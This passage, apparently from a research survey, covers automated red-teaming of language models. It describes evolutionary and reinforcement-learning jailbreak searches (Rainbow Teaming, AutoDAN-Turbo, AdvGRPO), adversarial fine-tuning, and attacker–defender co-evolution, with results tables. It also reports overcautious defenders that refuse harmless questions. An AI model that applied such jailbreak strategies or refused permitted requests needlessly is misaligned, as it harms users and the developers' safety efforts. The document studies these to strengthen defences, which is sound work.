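In Rainbow Teaming, people named the attack styles and wrote examples of each by hand. The mutator received those examples when it applied a style, so a role-play attack in the finished archive follows a pattern that people had already demonstrated. Samvelyan and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of categories to future work.

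A system with no list avoids that problem, but human ideas can still enter through the mutator's training text. Role-play prompts like DAN have circulated since 2022, and WildTeaming's thousands of tactics also came from the internet. Training data taken from the web probably includes many of them, along with research papers that explain why they work. A model asked to use any strategy may therefore reproduce a known one, and the resulting prompt can look exactly like an invention.

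One of AutoDAN-Turbo's experiments bears on this question, although it had a different purpose. Liu and colleagues started with a library of 21 strategies that the system had built with Llama 2 7B. They then had seven models continue as attackers, each against seven targets. Llama 2 7B added no strategies against any target, while each of the other six added between 2 and 14 against every target.

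Changing the target changes which attacks succeed, and so what selection favours. Yet Llama 2 7B produced no new strategies when it attacked new targets, while other attacking models did produce some. This suggests that the ideas came mostly from the attacking model and that selection mainly chose among them. It doesn't prove that the models were recalling strategies rather than inventing them, because Llama 2 7B was one of the weakest attackers in the test, and a more capable model may be better at both.

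A good reply to the objection is that people also build new ideas from things they have read, and we still count those ideas as inventions. Zymet and colleagues, whose own system relies on collected tactics, accept that systems like AutoDAN-Turbo may find strategies that no one has documented, though they call its tactics only "potentially novel". Selection is also useful even if the mutator only reproduces memorised tricks, because there may be a great many of them and the search shows which ones work against a particular target.

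Selection could also assemble an attack that the mutator would never write in one step. Each change might be ordinary, even if the result after 20 of them is not. The elbow-walking robot shows that this can happen when variation is random. Whether it happens with prompts is an open question, because existing results mostly describe the final prompts and not the steps that led to them.

### An experiment that would decide

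A convincing experiment would run several versions of one search with the same starting prompts, mutator and number of calls to the target. The versions would differ only as follows.

| Version | Earlier prompts become parents | Scores decide which prompts stay |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | yes | yes |
| Writing from scratch | no | yes |
| Coin toss | yes | no |

At the end, an independent judge would assess a random sample of all the prompts each version had generated, and people would check the apparent successes. Judging only the final archives could underrate the coin-toss version, which may have discarded its best prompts. If the full search generated many more working attacks than the coin-toss version, selection would be the cause, since nothing else differed. Each version would need several runs, because evolutionary searches vary a lot between runs.

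The researchers would also need to record every prompt's parent and score. Suppose a search ends with the question about Sydney, and its ancestry looks like this. (The success rates are invented.)

| Step | Question | How often it fools the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "What is the capital of Australia?" | 10% |
| 1 | "When did Canberra become the seat of government?" | 25% |
| 2 | "Which city was the seat of government before Canberra?" | 50% |
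| 3 | "In which year did Sydney stop being Australia's capital?" | 80% |

Here the false assumption came from a real weakness in the target, which tended to answer "Sydney" at step 2 when the right answer is Melbourne. The next question presupposed that wrong answer. Each step succeeded more often than the last, so selection would favour it. If the mutator had turned the first question directly into the last, recall would be a more likely explanation. The researchers could check by asking the same mutator for thousands of trick questions without giving it a parent question. If many of them contained false assumptions, the mutator could evidently already write such questions without selection.

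Existing records only partly meet this need. EvoFlint's shared memory makes the ancestry it stores less clear, and the family tree in the Rainbow Teaming paper is an illustration with some hypothetical branches.

Lastly, the researchers need to complete a list of known attacks before the search begins. It should cover the starting prompts, the named categories, the mutator's instructions and public collections such as WildTeaming's. Raters would then receive successful prompts from all three versions, mixed in random order with some written by people, without knowing where any prompt came from. They would match each prompt to an entry on the list or mark it as unlisted.

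Fixing the list in advance matters because almost any trick seems familiar once someone has explained it. Lehman and colleagues warn of this hindsight bias when they ask readers not to dismiss their contributors' surprise. A team that wants to announce a discovery can also make the opposite error by describing an old trick in new terms.

The comparison between versions matters more than the number of unlisted prompts. Suppose raters check 200 successful prompts from each version and mark 20 from the full search as unlisted. If they mark only two from the coin-toss version, selection probably led the search to new attacks. If they mark 19, the mutator would have produced the new attacks without selection.

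Researchers could test recall more directly by using a mutator whose training ended before a particular kind of attack became public. They would keep that attack out of the starting prompts, categories and instructions, and see whether the search found it. If it did, the mutator could not have copied published examples, though it could have drawn on older ideas that resemble the attack. One drawback is that the mutator would have to be an older model, and perhaps a weaker one.

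Of the studies discussed here, the comparison by Zymet and colleagues comes closest to equalising budgets, since it gave each method 10,000 trials and the same collection of ingredients. The trivia experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues comes closest to testing inheritance, since it compares reusing earlier questions with writing new ones. Neither includes a blind comparison with a fixed list. Zymet's team could add one fairly easily by having raters sort the finished prompts instead of the tactics that went into them. This would show whether the attacking model had added anything that wasn't in the collection.

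## Testing and training a model with evolved attacks

Whether or not a search finds a new kind of attack, it produces a collection of prompts that made a model fail. Developers can run these prompts on later versions of the model to see whether the failures persist. They can also train the model to answer them safely.

### Replaying attacks and training on them

Running an old archive on a new model resembles regression testing in software, where programmers keep a test for each bug they have fixed and rerun them all after every change. The prompts stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the model or the judge. The archive's labels show which kinds of attack have stopped working.

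A good result from replaying an archive against a newer version of a model can mislead, because replaying measures only how many old faults remain. Measuring how easily someone could find others takes a new search. Suppose an archive of 100 trivia questions, one per cell, fools the first version of a model 90 times and the second version five times. The developers have fixed most of the known failures, but a new search against the second version might still find a working question for 60 of the 100 cells.

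For training, developers pair each attack a with a safe response s. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make the safe responses more probable. With N pairs, it tries to reduce

loss = −(1/N) · [log P(s₁ | a₁) + … + log P(s_N | a_N)]

If the model gives a safe response a probability of 0.1, −log P for that pair is 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.9, −log P falls to 0.11. AutoDAN's fitness score has the same form, since it is the log-probability of a fixed piece of text. AutoDAN changes the prompt to make agreement more likely, while fine-tuning changes the model to make refusal more likely.

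If every safe response is a refusal, a model that refuses every request would score very well on this formula. Developers therefore have to check separately whether the trained model still answers harmless questions.

### Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues evolved 15 archives against Llama 2 7B chat, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. Llama 2 70B wrote a safe refusal for each of the 1,200 training prompts, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompt-refusal pairs.

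| Test | Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three archives kept for testing | GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Three archives kept for testing | Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search | GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

By GPT-4's count, the number of working prompts in the three test archives fell from about 276 to one.

The model's other abilities hardly changed. Its score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On reward models, which estimate how people would rate a reply, its average score fell from 0.518 to 0.513 for helpfulness and rose from 0.883 to 0.897 for safety. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to training only on attacks. They expect that adding ordinary helpful conversations would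 reverse it, but left that for later work.

### Why the three attack rates differ

The test archives contain new prompts, but these came from the same grid, mutator and judge as the training archives, and the search had evolved them against the same model. Since each archive has one prompt per cell, the trained model had seen about 12 examples of every combination of risk and style that appeared in the test. The fall to 0.3% shows that it learned more than the exact wording of the training prompts, but it may still have learned to recognise the mutator's writing style.

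PAIR searches differently, so the fall in its success rate to 0% is better evidence that the training had a wider effect. But PAIR had only 14 successful prompts against this model before the training, apparently the source of the 14%. It also used the same mutator as Rainbow Teaming, so the two sets of attacks may have been worded similarly. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether PAIR searched again after the training or the team reused its old prompts, which would be an easier test.

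The new search ran against the repaired model, so it could discard attacks that no longer worked and breed from any that worked. The test archives, by contrast, contained only attacks selected against the old model.

It also had many more attempts. A full run makes about 640 attempts per cell. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the search would find at least one working attack in

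1 − 0.997⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 0.85

or 85% of cells. Real attempts aren't independent, and early prompts in a run are weaker than those in a finished archive, so this isn't a prediction. It does show that 0.3% and 39% are compatible even if the search didn't adapt at all. The experiment can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of persistence, but a determined attacker would have both.

The 39% figure is therefore the most useful of the three for a developer who wants to know how the model will fare against such an attacker. Since late 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences have generally broken those defences far more often than attacks did in the original tests.

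### Fine-tuning compared with a system prompt

The 39% can also be compared fairly with the result for a defence that needs no training, the safety system prompt that Llama 2's developers had withdrawn. In each row below, Rainbow Teaming attacked the model with the defence in place, and GPT-4 judged the results.

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| System prompt stressing helpfulness | 82% |
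| System prompt stressing helpfulness and safety | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,200 attacks | 39% |

The safety prompt achieved more than three quarters of the reduction that fine-tuning did, without archives or training. Comparing its 51% with fine-tuning's 0.3% on the test archives would greatly overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because those archives are a much easier test.

The safety prompt caused refusals of harmless questions that looked dangerous, but Samvelyan and colleagues don't say how many. They also report no equivalent test of the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell which defence caused more needless refusals. The maths and knowledge tests don't measure this, because their questions rarely look dangerous. A small change in the average helpfulness score could also hide a large change on a few sensitive topics. A better test would use questions such as "Which poison killed Socrates?",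 which a model should answer but might refuse after training on hundreds of attacks about poisons and killing.

### Meta's use of Rainbow Teaming for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists Rainbow Teaming as one source of the adversarial prompts in the models' safety data. This supports part of the claim in Samvelyan's thesis that the method helped evaluate and improve the models. Meta also tried to limit needless refusals when it trained Llama 3.

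The developers mixed safety data with ordinary helpful examples and added a set of borderline prompts, which teach a model to tell unsafe requests from ones that only seem unsafe. They used proportionally more borderline prompts in the hardest risk areas. Both kinds of prompt also went into a later stage of training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

They tracked the violation rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe reply, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable requests that the model declines. The best mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70-billion version to reach similar safety. It was also worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones, so it had a less favourable balance between the two rates. An archive that makes a large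 model safer with few extra false refusals may therefore make a small one noticeably less useful.

English safety training didn't carry over readily to other languages, and the developers had to collect data for each one. An archive of English prompts would presumably have the same limitation.

The published results describe the finished models, which learned from many kinds of data, so the results can't show how much the evolved prompts contributed. The models also remained vulnerable to Rainbow Teaming. In later tests by Dang and colleagues, it succeeded more than a third of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a model from this family.

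Filters have the same trade-off. Meta trained Llama Guard 3, a newer version of its safety classifier, partly on the data collected for safety fine-tuning. The table shows the classifier's effect in English on the largest Llama 3 model.

| Where the filter acts | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | −76% | +95% |
| Output only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

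These are relative changes. Suppose a model without the filter gives 10 unsafe replies to a set of harmful prompts and refuses 30 of 1,000 borderline ones. Filtering the output would leave 2.5 unsafe replies on average and raise the refusals to about 38. Filtering the input as well would prevent roughly one more unsafe reply and cause about 23 more refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the unsafe replies are. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that developers can switch the filter on for only some categories of harm.

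### Training on more varied attacks

Fine-tuning teaches a model only about the attacks in its training set, so a more varied set should protect against more attackers. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) with GFlowNets, the attackers trained to sample prompts in proportion to their reward.

Training the attacker took two stages. The first collected every prompt that passed thresholds for both harmfulness and natural wording. The second started again from the original attacker and trained it on the whole collection, weighting each prompt equally. This second stage made the balance between success and variety less sensitive to the exact reward settings, and it took less than 5% of the total training time.

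Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a target to refuse the prompts that this attacker produced. They report that the target resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods, and was more robust than targets fine-tuned on those methods' prompts. They also report no loss of performance on other tasks, though a model can keep its general abilities and still refuse harmless requests more often. They measured harm with a toxicity classifier, which they acknowledge is only an approximation.

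Kwon and colleagues made a broader comparison that included Rainbow Teaming. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on attacks from four methods, then tested each copy against all four. The columns show which method's attacks a copy was trained on, and the rows show which method was used to attack it.

| Attacker | No added training | Standard GFlowNet | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
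|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

The copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks resisted Rainbow Teaming but remained vulnerable to both GFlowNets. The copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, which were more varied by the team's measure, resisted all four methods. Kwon and colleagues attribute Rainbow Teaming's poor results as an attacker to its fixed grid. The grid could also explain why training on its prompts gave less protection.

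A shortage of examples could also explain it. The team wanted about 900 attacks from each method and duplicated the successful ones when there were too few. The main results give Rainbow Teaming a success rate of 66.1% before the added training, but another part of the paper reports 38 successful prompts out of 1,024, or 3.7%. If the lower figure is right, the copy of the model may have trained on the same few dozen attacks over and over, and the drop to 1.8% would mean that training only halved Rainbow Teaming's success rate.

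Every copy was also trained on two public sets of safety data. The comparison includes no copy trained on those sets alone, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from them.

The attackers probably didn't adapt to the repaired copies. PPO, for example, fell from 91.7% to almost zero against all four copies, which would be surprising if it had retrained on each one. The low figures in the table are therefore more comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 0.3% on its test archives than to the 39% from a new search.

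Scores on MMLU stayed between 60.1% and 60.2%, compared with 60.4% before the added training. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies weren't refusing everything. This is fair, but a model could keep its MMLU score and still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as what poison killed Socrates.

### Testing four generations of Gemma

Developers release new versions of a model every few months, and safety doesn't necessarily improve each time. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same MAP-Elites search against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The grid again combined six strategies with six encodings, but categories of harm replaced the bands of prompt length. Each model had three runs of about 10,000 prompts each.

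An attack counted as successful if Llama 3.1 8B, the judge, classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal. The table gives averages over the three runs, except for the plain requests, which had one run per model.

| Measure | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of evolved attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Success rate for cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
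| Success rate for misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Success rate of plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the hardest. Every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

However, three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the high results from the low ones completely, one in each direction. So even a perfect separation has a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, but Mitra later traced them to an error in the program and withdrew them.

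The study also tested the archives as a repeatable check by running each one on the other three generations. A replay took about eight minutes, compared with about four hours for a new search. But archives from the other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while a new search reached 33.7%. A developer who had tested Gemma 3 only with attacks evolved on Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 might have concluded that the new model was safer, when the new search suggested it was less safe.

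Some of that drop would occur even between two equally vulnerable models, because an archive keeps the attacks that happened to work on the model it was evolved against. A low score on an old archive is therefore weak evidence of progress, though a high score would clearly show that the model is still vulnerable.

The study's own results contradict Mitra's argument that fixed tests would have missed the rise in Gemma 3 entirely. The plain requests came from HarmBench, a fixed test, and they too succeeded about twice as often on Gemma 3 as on Gemma 2. The search made the difference larger and revealed many more failures, but it wasn't needed to detect the change.

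Conclusions about replay depend heavily on what counts as a success. The first version of the paper counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, so 44% to 46% of the attacks from other generations worked on Gemma 3, though most of those replies were harmless. The stricter rule counts only replies that a small judge model calls harmful, and it is also imperfect. When Llama 3.1 70B checked 46 replies that the judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34.

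The results can't show why Gemma 3 did worse. It was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests this may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so image input alone doesn't make a model unsafe. The models also grew with each generation, and their training data and methods probably changed. A more capable model may give fuller answers to disguised requests that a weaker one fails to understand.

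Success rates by category are more useful to a developer than the overall rate. On Gemma 4, cybercrime attacks almost stopped working, while about half of the misinformation attacks still succeeded, although that figure varied widely between runs. If more runs confirmed the pattern, the next round of safety data would need misinformation examples more than additional cybercrime ones.

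## Attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to search for attacks, retrained the target model on them and searched again, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 39%. Developers could repeat this cycle, training each time on the attacks that still work. If the attacker also learns from each round, the two sides co-evolve, meaning that each changes in response to the other. More rounds might make the model steadily safer, or they might only replace one weakness with another.

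### Alternating rounds and joint training

Meta's *MART* (multi-round automatic red-teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this loop. The attacker and the target started from the same 65-billion-parameter language model, and training started with about 1,700 hand-written adversarial prompts. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
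2. The target answers the new prompts. One reward model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness.
3. If an answer scores low on safety, its prompt becomes a training example for the attacker, paired with the older prompt that inspired it.
4. If an answer scores high on both safety and helpfulness, it becomes a training example for the target.

The helpfulness score keeps the target from learning to refuse everything. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a question about avoiding tax listed legal ways to save money. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it qualified. A refusal of a different prompt also scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the program left it out.

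After four rounds, the share of unsafe replies had fallen by up to 84.7%. This is a relative change, like a fall from 20% to about 3%, and the target had little safety training to begin with. By the last round, the target's safety had stopped changing much, and the team had to sample several answers to each prompt to collect enough training data. We can't tell from a score based only on this attacker's prompts whether the target had become safe or the attacker had stopped finding new attacks.

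Other systems update both the attacker and the defender within a single training run, usually by reinforcement learning. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one model in both roles. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGRPO, which trains two separate models, and compared it with AdvGame, an earlier two-model system.

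| System | How the attacker changes | How the defender changes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | evolutionary search | fine-tuning on refusals | one retraining, then a new search |
| MART | fine-tuning on successful prompts | fine-tuning on safe, helpful answers | alternating rounds |
| Self-RedTeam | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | one model learns both roles together |
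| AdvGRPO | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | the two models take turns every 10 steps |
| AdvGame | learning from better and worse outputs | learning from better and worse outputs | two models train together |

Only Rainbow Teaming's attacker is clearly evolutionary. Qiao and colleagues describe MART as co-evolution, and it does derive new prompts from selected earlier ones, but its attacker also learns by updating its weights. Their own system, EvoFlint, evolves attacks against a fixed target. Most of the evidence on long contests between attackers and defenders therefore comes from reinforcement learning, though the basic problem is the same for any kind of attacker.

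### A game with two attacks

Suppose there are only two attacks, A and B, and the developers can train their model against one at a time. The table gives the attacker's success rate.

| | Model trained on A | Model trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 80% |
| Attack B | 80% | 10% |

If each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move, the game goes as follows.

| Step | Move | Success rate |
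|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker uses A on a model trained on B | 80% |
| 2 | The developers retrain the model on A | 10% |
| 3 | The attacker switches to B | 80% |
| 4 | The developers retrain the model on B | 10% |

The fifth step is the same as the first, so the cycle never ends. Developers who measured attack success only after each retraining would see 10% every time and might believe they had fixed the problem.

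The game does have a stable point if both sides choose at random. Let q be the probability that the attacker faces the model trained on A. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

attack A: 10q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 70q

attack B: 80q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 70q

Attack A works better when q is below 0.5, and attack B works better when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.5 both succeed 45% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one. The same calculation for the defender also gives 0.5, so each side should use its two options equally often. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

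A success rate of 45% is better for the developers than 80%, but it isn't safe. If the system picked one of the two models at random for every request, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.55¹⁰).

The cycle continues only because the model loses its resistance to B when it is trained to resist A. The developers can do much better by keeping an archive of old attacks and training on A and B together. If the model can learn both defences, each attack succeeds 10% of the time and switching no longer helps the attacker.

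Whether a model can learn to resist two attacks at once depends on the defences it uses. Suppose attack A uses trivia questions with a false assumption, such as "In which year did Sydney stop being Australia's capital?" A model could learn to resist it by disputing any surprising assumption. Attack B could then ask when Melbourne stopped being Australia's seat of government, which sounds equally wrong but has a correct answer, 1927. A model that knows the history can handle both questions, but one that simply disputes surprising assumptions can't, however many examples the archive holds.

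### Arms races between programs

Biologists use the term Red Queen dynamics for constant adaptation that brings no lasting advantage. The name comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. The two-attack game is a simple case, since both sides keep changing and neither gets ahead.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied these dynamics in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. MAP-Elites kept the best ones in a grid sorted by how many processes they started and how much memory they used. The search did worse when the team replaced the grid with a single cell.

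In their first experiment, the team ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, which never changed. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of these opponents, but a typical one managed only 27.9%, because it had specialised in the opponent it evolved against. A set of attacks evolved against one target can likewise look impressive because the attacks have specialised in that target.

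In the second experiment, the opponents changed over the rounds because each new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The team repeated this process from 96 human-written starting programs, then tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied with a growing share of these unfamiliar opponents. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before.

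The team varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Facing the last ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of cycles by 77%, where a cycle is three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. This supports keeping an archive of old attacks. However, warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest champion, so the archive doesn't explain the whole improvement.

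A growing archive also dilutes the influence of each new opponent. With ten stored champions, the newest counts for a tenth of a warrior's score. Similarly, a few new attacks could have little effect on a model that trains on thousands of old ones, unless the developers give the new ones extra weight.

Core War is an easier setting for studying attackers and defenders that adapt to each other than language-model safety. A warrior only has to survive and win, while a chatbot has to resist attacks and still be useful to other users. The human-written warriors were also fixed, so the results show that the champions coped with unfamiliar opponents, but not whether they would cope with opponents that adapted to them.

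### A defender that refuses everything

In the two-attack game, a third defence would be to refuse every request. Both attacks would succeed 0% of the time against it, so the defender would always choose it.

Self-RedTeam's theoretical guarantee depends on the defender's option to refuse. In the game it covers, a reward model scores each reply from −1 to 1, with unsafe replies below zero and plain refusals at exactly zero. The guarantee is that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least zero. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time and pushing the average below zero, so the two sides wouldn't be at equilibrium.

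The guarantee covers only what the reward model classifies as unsafe, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy it. Nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium, and in the two-attack game best replies cycle around the equilibrium forever. Liu and colleagues accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and they present the theorem as a reason to train both sides rather than as a guarantee about the finished model.

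To discourage needless refusals, Self-RedTeam also gives the attacker harmless requests to rewrite so that they look dangerous. The attacker wins if the defender refuses a rewritten request. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender's total is as follows.

| Request | Reply | Safe reply? | Right to refuse or answer? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
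| Harmful | harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that correctly tells harmful requests from harmless ones averages 2. AdvGRPO uses a similar rule. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and the defender earns reward on those only for relevant, detailed answers.

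### When the defender wins too early

AdvGRPO gets its name from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage shows how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attacks earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attack gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail completely, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

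An attacker and a defender can stop adapting to each other early if one side dominates. When Bullwinkel and colleagues began with two untrained models, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a good one. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a public test set, succeeded against the finished defender 21.8% of the time with this head start and 32.1% without it. These are averages over three runs, and results without the head start varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

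A stronger attacker also seemed to produce a stronger defender. The same 7-billion-parameter defender was safer on all four safety tests after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than after training against one its own size, though the team ran each pairing only once.

### An attacker that narrows

AdvGRPO's attackers became very successful but repetitive. In tests against GPT-4.1, nearly all their attacks used some kind of fictional framing. Adding a reward for less predictable wording lowered Self-BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, from 0.42 to 0.30. It also lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the underlying strategies remained much the same. A second method kept the wording from becoming more predictable without reducing success, but it didn't make the attacks more varied.

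In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this narrowing with different settings. Tava trained the attacker, Qwen2.5 14B, with GRPO and rewarded it only for successful attacks. The defender, Phi-4-mini, trained on pairs of replies in which a short refusal was preferred to the harmful answer that an attack had drawn. It also trained on harmless requests, where an answer was preferred to a refusal. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. The runs used 110,592 training attacks in total.

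To measure variety, Tava collected eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and converted them into vectors. If d₀ is the average distance between the untrained attacker's attacks on one request, and d is the same average for the trained attacker, the share of diversity retained is

retention = (sum of d over all requests) / (sum of d₀ over all requests)

For two trivia topics whose average distances fall from 0.20 to 0.12 and from 0.30 to 0.18, retention is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The table shows the results of the three runs. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 requests on which the attacker's first attack worked against the original, untrained defender.

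| Run | Diversity retained after 12 rounds | First-attempt success before training | First-attempt success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their variety while becoming far more successful. The measure may exaggerate the loss, because longer attacks tend to look more alike and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the share of variety they kept to between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also stopped training after seeing interim results that had already crossed the study's threshold for narrowing, which could make the final figures look more certain than they are.

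This study had no run with a fixed defender, so it couldn't show whether the arms race caused the narrowing. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions. The last column gives the share of all test attacks that succeeded against the untrained defender.

| Version | Retention after 12 attacker updates | Retention after 24 | Success after 24 |
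|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps learning | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender keeps learning, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so an adapting defender isn't the cause. Updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing but not prevented it. But each version was run only once, and the first two already differed in retention by 0.16 at the first defender update, even though their settings had been identical until then.

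Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall. Attacks that resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled a failure. Rewarding only success would therefore push the attacker towards a small set of similar attacks, and no part of the training rewarded variety. A small penalty discouraged the attacker from straying far from the original model, but the attacks narrowed anyway. A genetic algorithm without niching narrows in much the same way. Tava didn't test its explanation by changing the reward.

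The defender in these runs was also weak. Each of its updates used at most 96 training pairs, and when both sides learned at full speed, more than half of the training attacks still succeeded against the updated model near the end of the run. A defender that learned faster could have blocked the attacker's usual approach and forced it to find another.

Self-RedTeam's results point in that direction, since its attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The two findings may be compatible, because Tava's adapting version also kept far more variety at the halfway point. But Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites many different starting prompts and has to preserve their intent, which may have helped keep its attacks varied.

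An attacker that narrows to a few strategies also limits the defender, which learns to resist only the attacks it meets. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why their defender remained fairly vulnerable to DAN prompts. They suggest rewarding new strategies or adding varied attacks from outside the training run. A quality-diversity archive could supply those attacks.

### Facing a different attacker

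The main test of co-evolution is whether the defender can resist an attacker it didn't train with. Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because all the defenders in it started as the same model, Qwen2.5 7B. The first three columns show how often attacks from public collections succeeded. The last shows how often the defender answered harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous.

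| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN prompts | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame had the strongest safety results, cutting attack success by about nine tenths on WildJailbreak and about three quarters on DAN prompts. But it refused or avoided nearly one in five of the harmless questions, compared with about one in twenty for the original model. AdvGRPO was less safe on the WildJailbreak and DAN attacks but answered the harmless questions almost as often as the original model. On another set of harmless requests, from WildJailbreak, AdvGame answered more than AdvGRPO with the larger attacker (94.4% compared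 with 88.8%).

The figures for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam come from AdvGame's paper, which doesn't describe the two systems' training data in this comparison, so we can't tell how much the test attacks differed from those seen in training. Self-RedTeam's results here are modest, whereas its own paper reports reductions in attack success of up to 95%. That figure is the largest reduction across several models and 14 benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to the typical result.

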